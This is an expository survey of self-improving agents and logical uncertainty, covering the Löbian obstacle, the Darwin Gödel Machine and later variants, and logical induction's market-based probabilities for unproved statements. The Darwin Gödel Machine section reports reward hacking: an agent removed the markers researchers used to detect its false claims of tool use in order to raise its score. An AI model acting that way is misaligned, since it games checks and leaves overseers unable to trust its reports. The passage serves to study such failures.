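Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working system of this kind. It runs programs that can change the rules of the language they are written in, but only if each change comes with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. Amin gives an example of each outcome:

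- One change makes a number in the position of an instruction mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The system accepts it, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3.
- Another doubles every numerical result. The system refuses it, because (+ 1 2) would give 6.

A person, a language model or a search program can propose a change, and nobody has to trust the proposer. The system can change its own standard for accepting proofs only if a checker one level up approves. The people who run the system still have to trust Lean itself.

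### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

A common objection to this research is that engineers routinely verify programs by choosing ones they can analyse, and an agent could do the same with its successors. People also predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound, and it isn't obvious why an AI would need such a proof.

The comparison with program verification deals with the problem raised by Rice's theorem better than the one raised by Löb's. A might be able to analyse B in full, but B will build C, and C will build D, using designs that A can't foresee. To trust the hundredth generation, A has to rely on the claim that each generation approves only safe successors. To make this claim, A has to infer "it is safe" from "its builder proved that it is safe". A's own designers make the same inference when they say that A is safe because it makes only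 changes it has proved to be safe.

This defence assumes that the agent needs something like mathematical certainty. MIRI argues that it might, since people already use formal logic for software that must not fail, such as autopilots. But MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces Fallenstein and Soares's review of this work, concedes that real agents are unlikely to "base their behavior entirely on formal proofs". The review uses proofs because they seemed the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor in general terms. Even there, according to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the agents use a descending chain of systems, each able to prove the next one consistent.

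MIRI also notes that many of the same obstacles reappear in early systems that assign probabilities to statements, though later systems called logical inductors achieve a form of self-trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a still lower requirement, that an agent can approximately trust its successor for a limited time.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent can prove its successor will meet a standard only if somebody has written the standard down. Kumar (2017), who worked on verified software, called proofs about AI "premature" because nobody had a clear specification to prove.

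### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in any important way by proof. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
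2. Have the parent edit its own code to produce a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it works and can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

The archive keeps agents with low scores too, because a poor agent can have good descendants.

The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in published software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working, such as more precise editing of files. The agents couldn't change the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive, whereas a true Gödel machine could rewrite the corresponding part of itself.

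Later systems changed both the test and the fixed procedure. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's score on programming tasks doesn't match its capacity to produce better agents. Their system, presented at a 2026 conference, therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share what they have learned instead of passing it only from parent to child. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, another 2026 system, lets agents edit the procedure for making changes as well, which has improved performance in several fields.

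Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because no agent has to prove anything about its successor's reasoning, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. A proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem covers every later change that follows from the present one, while a test covers only the tasks in it. Wang and colleagues found that a good score can be a poor guide even to how the next generation will perform.

Agents can also learn to pass the test without doing what it is meant to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with that score as its reward could have proved that the same change was optimal and made it.

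## Probabilities for statements not yet proved, from 2013

Mathematicians often have evidence for a statement before they have a proof. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write that this tempted them to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. They note that probability theory lacks the tools to determine how much more confidence was justified.

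There are two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a computer runs a program you know on an input you don't know, such as the result of a coin toss. You have to look at the coin to know what the computer will print. But if the program has no input and prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you already have all the information you need and only lack the time to work it out. This second kind, uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, is called logical uncertainty.

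### Why ordinary probability requires certainty

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This then follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the laws and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit, and of every other theorem, without having worked it out. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

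The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets on which that person is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can do the same to anyone who hasn't, so this argument also requires people to know every theorem.

No algorithm can meet this requirement for arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem of PA a probability of 1. Suppose that P is such a function. Then a program could do the following:

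1. Go through the statements of arithmetic in a fixed order.
2. For each statement, compute two probabilities more and more accurately: that the statement is true along with everything accepted so far, and that its negation is. Stop when one of them is clearly above 0. At least one must be, because they add up to the probability of everything accepted so far.
3. Accept the statement or its negation accordingly.

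The accepted statements can't contradict each other or PA, because a contradiction has probability 0. They would therefore form a complete and consistent formal system that contains PA, which Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem rules out.

The best possible result is a limit-computable function. For example, a program can provisionally accept each statement in turn, and revise its choices whenever it finds that PA and the earlier choices refute one. Each choice eventually stops changing, and we can give probability 1 to the statements the program ends up accepting and 0 to the rest. Averaging several such functions gives probabilities in between. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because nobody can tell how close the program is to its final answer, and a near miss is no better than a wide one.

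### What the probability of an independent statement could mean

No proof or refutation in PA will settle a bet on a statement that is independent of PA, so it isn't obvious what the statement's probability should measure. One natural answer is the chance that the statement is true of the whole numbers. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that fits this answer. It requires the probability that every number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have it.

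This works well for Con(PA). PA proves of each number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so each of these statements has probability 1, and the condition then gives Con(PA) probability 1 too. But Mercier and colleagues show that the condition gives every true statement of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so it can't represent uncertainty about arithmetic.

Such a function isn't even limit computable. Arithmetic can define every limit-computable function, so if this one were limit computable, arithmetic could define which of its own statements are true. It can't, by a result now called Tarski's theorem, which Gödel had found while working toward incompleteness.

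The alternative is to drop Gaifman's condition and spread the probability over the completions of PA. A completion is a consistent set of statements that includes PA and either proves or refutes every statement in PA's language. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the completions that contain it. Con(PA) is in some completions and not in others, so its probability could be 0.9. The completions that leave it out are false of the ordinary whole numbers, but PA can't rule them out. Such a probability measures how someone weighs the possibilities that the axioms leave open. It also makes sense for the continuum hypothesis, even if, as Feferman suspected, there is no fact about whether it is true.

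### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetic can't define its own truth. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in the theorem: a system can have nearly exact beliefs about its own probabilities.

They add a symbol P to the language, so that P(⌜A⌝) means "the probability that this system gives to A". They then prove that any consistent theory has an assignment of probabilities that obeys the usual laws and also this principle, for all fractions a and b:

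if a < P(A) < b, then the statement "a < P(⌜A⌝) < b" has probability 1.

For example, if the system gives A a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap prevents a paradox. The diagonal lemma provides a statement D equivalent to "P(⌜D⌝) < 0.8", or "my probability is below 0.8".

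- If D's probability is below 0.8, the system is certain that it is. The system is therefore certain of D, so the probability is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If D's probability is above 0.8, the system is certain of that. It is therefore certain that D is false, so the probability is 0, which is also a contradiction.

The probability must therefore be exactly 0.8. The system is then certain that the probability is extremely close to 0.8, but assigns an 80 per cent chance that it is below 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.8 or more. If the principle used "at most" instead of "less than", the system would have to be certain that the probability is at least 0.8, and the contradiction would return.

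Under this solution, the system gives an 80 per cent chance that D's probability is below 0.8, yet oddly rules out a shortfall of 0.1, 0.01, or any other specific fraction. Similarly, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that a contradiction exists but rules out every particular candidate.

The principle also does not settle the probability of a "truth-teller", a statement equivalent to "my probability is above 0.8". It allows such a statement a probability of 0 or 1. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question about provability, and *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse truth-tellers with a probabilistic version of that theorem. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Under this adaptation, it may be possible to say only that a statement's probability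 lies somewhere from 0 to 1.

The 2013 proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that the probabilities exist but not how to compute them. If the theory includes PA, no algorithm can compute them, because they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1.

### Shares in statements

Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the requirement that an agent's probabilities obey all the laws at every moment. Their agent revises its probabilities every day, and each day's probabilities are computable. The agent also receives a growing list of theorems, which on day n might contain everything that PA proves in at most n characters.

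"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in how much it buys or sells.

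We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to all statements that is consistent with the theorems listed so far, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all of these assignments, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any sequence of computable prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

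Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then and gains 50 cents on every purchase from then on. The market therefore fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. The prices of independent statements must therefore be consistent with each other, even though none of their shares ever pays out.

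*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, notes that the exact definition of an efficient trader is not crucial. A stricter definition makes the criterion easier to meet but lets the market miss more patterns.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that some algorithm meets the criterion for any computable list of theorems. The algorithm works in four steps:

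1. List all efficient traders. No algorithm can tell which programs are efficient, so the list pairs every program with every possible time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day.
2. Give each trader a budget. For b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, make a copy of the trader that scales down its orders whenever it might otherwise lose more than b dollars.
3. Combine the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The weights are small enough that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
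4. Each day, find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing.

The last step is possible because the orders are continuous. Suppose a statement's price is x dollars, one trader buys 0.8 − x shares, and another buys 1.2 − 3x, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 2 − 4x shares, which is zero when x is 0.5. At that price, the first buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3. If a trader could instead buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price.

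When there are many statements, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as the argument about published forecasts does. The rule is to raise the price of whatever the firm is buying and lower the price of whatever it is selling, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. By the theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches through all lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Over all days the firm gains at most $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

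The same method handles the liar-like statement. For each day n, let Dₙ be equivalent to "the price of Dₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 80 cents as n grows. If it stayed clearly lower, Dₙ would be true and traders could profit by buying it. If it stayed clearly higher, Dₙ would be false and they could profit by selling it. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it will be above or below. Each Dₙ is still either true or false, and anyone can find out which after day n by computing the price precisely enough. The fraction of these statements that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent again and again.

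### Prices of statements that PA cannot settle

The price of every statement converges, because a trader could exploit a price that kept swinging by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of $1, so they form a probability distribution over the completions of PA. The limiting price of an independent statement is strictly between $0 and $1.

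The price can't fall to zero, because a trader starting with $1 could then exploit the market. The trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect more and more shares without ever spending more than $1 in total. Since PA never refutes the statement, there would always be a remaining assignment on which each share was worth $1. A similar argument, with a trader that sells shares, shows that the price can't rise to $1. The price also has a minimum that depends on the statement's complexity, equal to a constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the statement.

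The probability the agent assigns to Con(PA) therefore never approaches 1, even though Con(PA) is true. But the agent does come to expect that nobody will find a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true for any other consistent formal system, including stronger ones such as ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. If the agent's designers want it to accept Con(PA) outright, they can condition its probabilities on Con(PA), which gives a logical inductor for the stronger system PA + Con(PA).

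The agent also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its price for a statement today is approximately what it expects the price to be at a later date, since otherwise a trader could profit from the predictable change. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which says roughly that

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > p) is at least about p.

The agent treats its own future confidence in A as evidence that A is true. For example, if it now gives A a probability of 20 per cent, its probability for A conditional on later giving A more than 95 per cent is still at least about 95 per cent.

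The agent's trust in its later probabilities doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent isn't proving that whatever it comes to believe is true. The trust also has an exception for paradoxes. If A is equivalent to "my later probability for A will be below 50 per cent", then A is false whenever that probability is 50 per cent or more, and the agent recognises this. The theorem about this trust therefore uses a slightly blurred threshold instead of a sharp one.

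The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from having this kind of trust. A logical inductor avoids the obstacle by accepting less than certainty, but the theorem covers only its trust in its own later prices, not in a successor with a different design. A logical inductor also has no method of its own for choosing actions.

### Programs that stop and programs that don't

A program that assigned 0 to every statement and changed this to 1 whenever it found a proof would also eventually be right about every theorem. Logical inductors do better because they can recognise a pattern before the proofs are found. Suppose an efficient program prints one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that the nth takes far more than n days to find. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could profit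 without limit by buying a share each time and waiting for the proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After finding enough of them correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before anyone had proved it.

These results apply to the halting problem too. If an efficient method produces programs that all stop, the agent comes to expect each new one to stop, even if running it would take far too long. If the method produces programs that PA can prove never stop, the agent comes to expect each new one to run forever.

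The hardest programs are those that never stop although PA can't prove it. Suppose q is one of them, and let f again be any computable function. As n grows, the price on day n of "q stops within f(n) steps" approaches zero. Each of these statements is short even if f(n) is enormous, and a proof in PA could refute it by tracing q for f(n) steps, so the agent can learn the pattern. But "q stops at some point" is independent of PA, so its price stays above some fixed positive amount. The agent comes to expect that q won't stop within any time limit a program can calculate, though it never becomes certain that q runs forever.

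The agent can also have reasonable beliefs about outputs it can't yet compute. For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, where PA can prove this for each input by running the program but can't prove it for all inputs at once. On day n, the prices of "it prints 0 on input n", "it prints 1 on input n" and "it prints 2 on input n" therefore add up to almost exactly $1, long before anyone can tell which is right. If no efficient method can predict certain far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

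None of this solves the halting problem, because no program can compute how long the learning takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. We could then decide whether PA proves any statement A by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of A. The other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one calculated for that margin, on which the price of A is below $1 by more than the margin. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the limiting price is below $1, so the second succeeds. But no algorithm can decide what PA proves, so no program can calculate that day.

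### What the guarantees are worth

The algorithm is very slow. Every day it simulates a growing collection of traders and then searches by brute force through lists of fractions for suitable prices. It also has no step for deciding which questions matter. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable but has influenced practical methods that combine the advice of many forecasters.

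A more basic limitation is that the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. If someone replaces all the prices for the first billion days with zeros, the result is still a logical inductor, because the criterion depends only on what happens in the long run. So even if the price of the nth theorem on day n is guaranteed to approach $1 as n grows, the agent could be wrong about every theorem anyone will ever care about. The particular algorithm may do better, but the theorems don't guarantee that it does.

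*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer for an agent that runs out of time to find a proof. Its example is FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots with enough time cooperate, by Löb's theorem, because a proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate. But FairBot treats a statement it has nearly proved the same as one it has no evidence for, whereas an agent that assigned probabilities to statements could distinguish between them.

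Mercier and colleagues, who don't discuss logical induction, end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned A and "if A, then B", not that it know every theorem in advance. A logical inductor meets much of this request, because its daily prices are computable and it learns over time. But Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities still applies, because nobody can calculate when a logical inductor's price for a theorem will be close to its limit.
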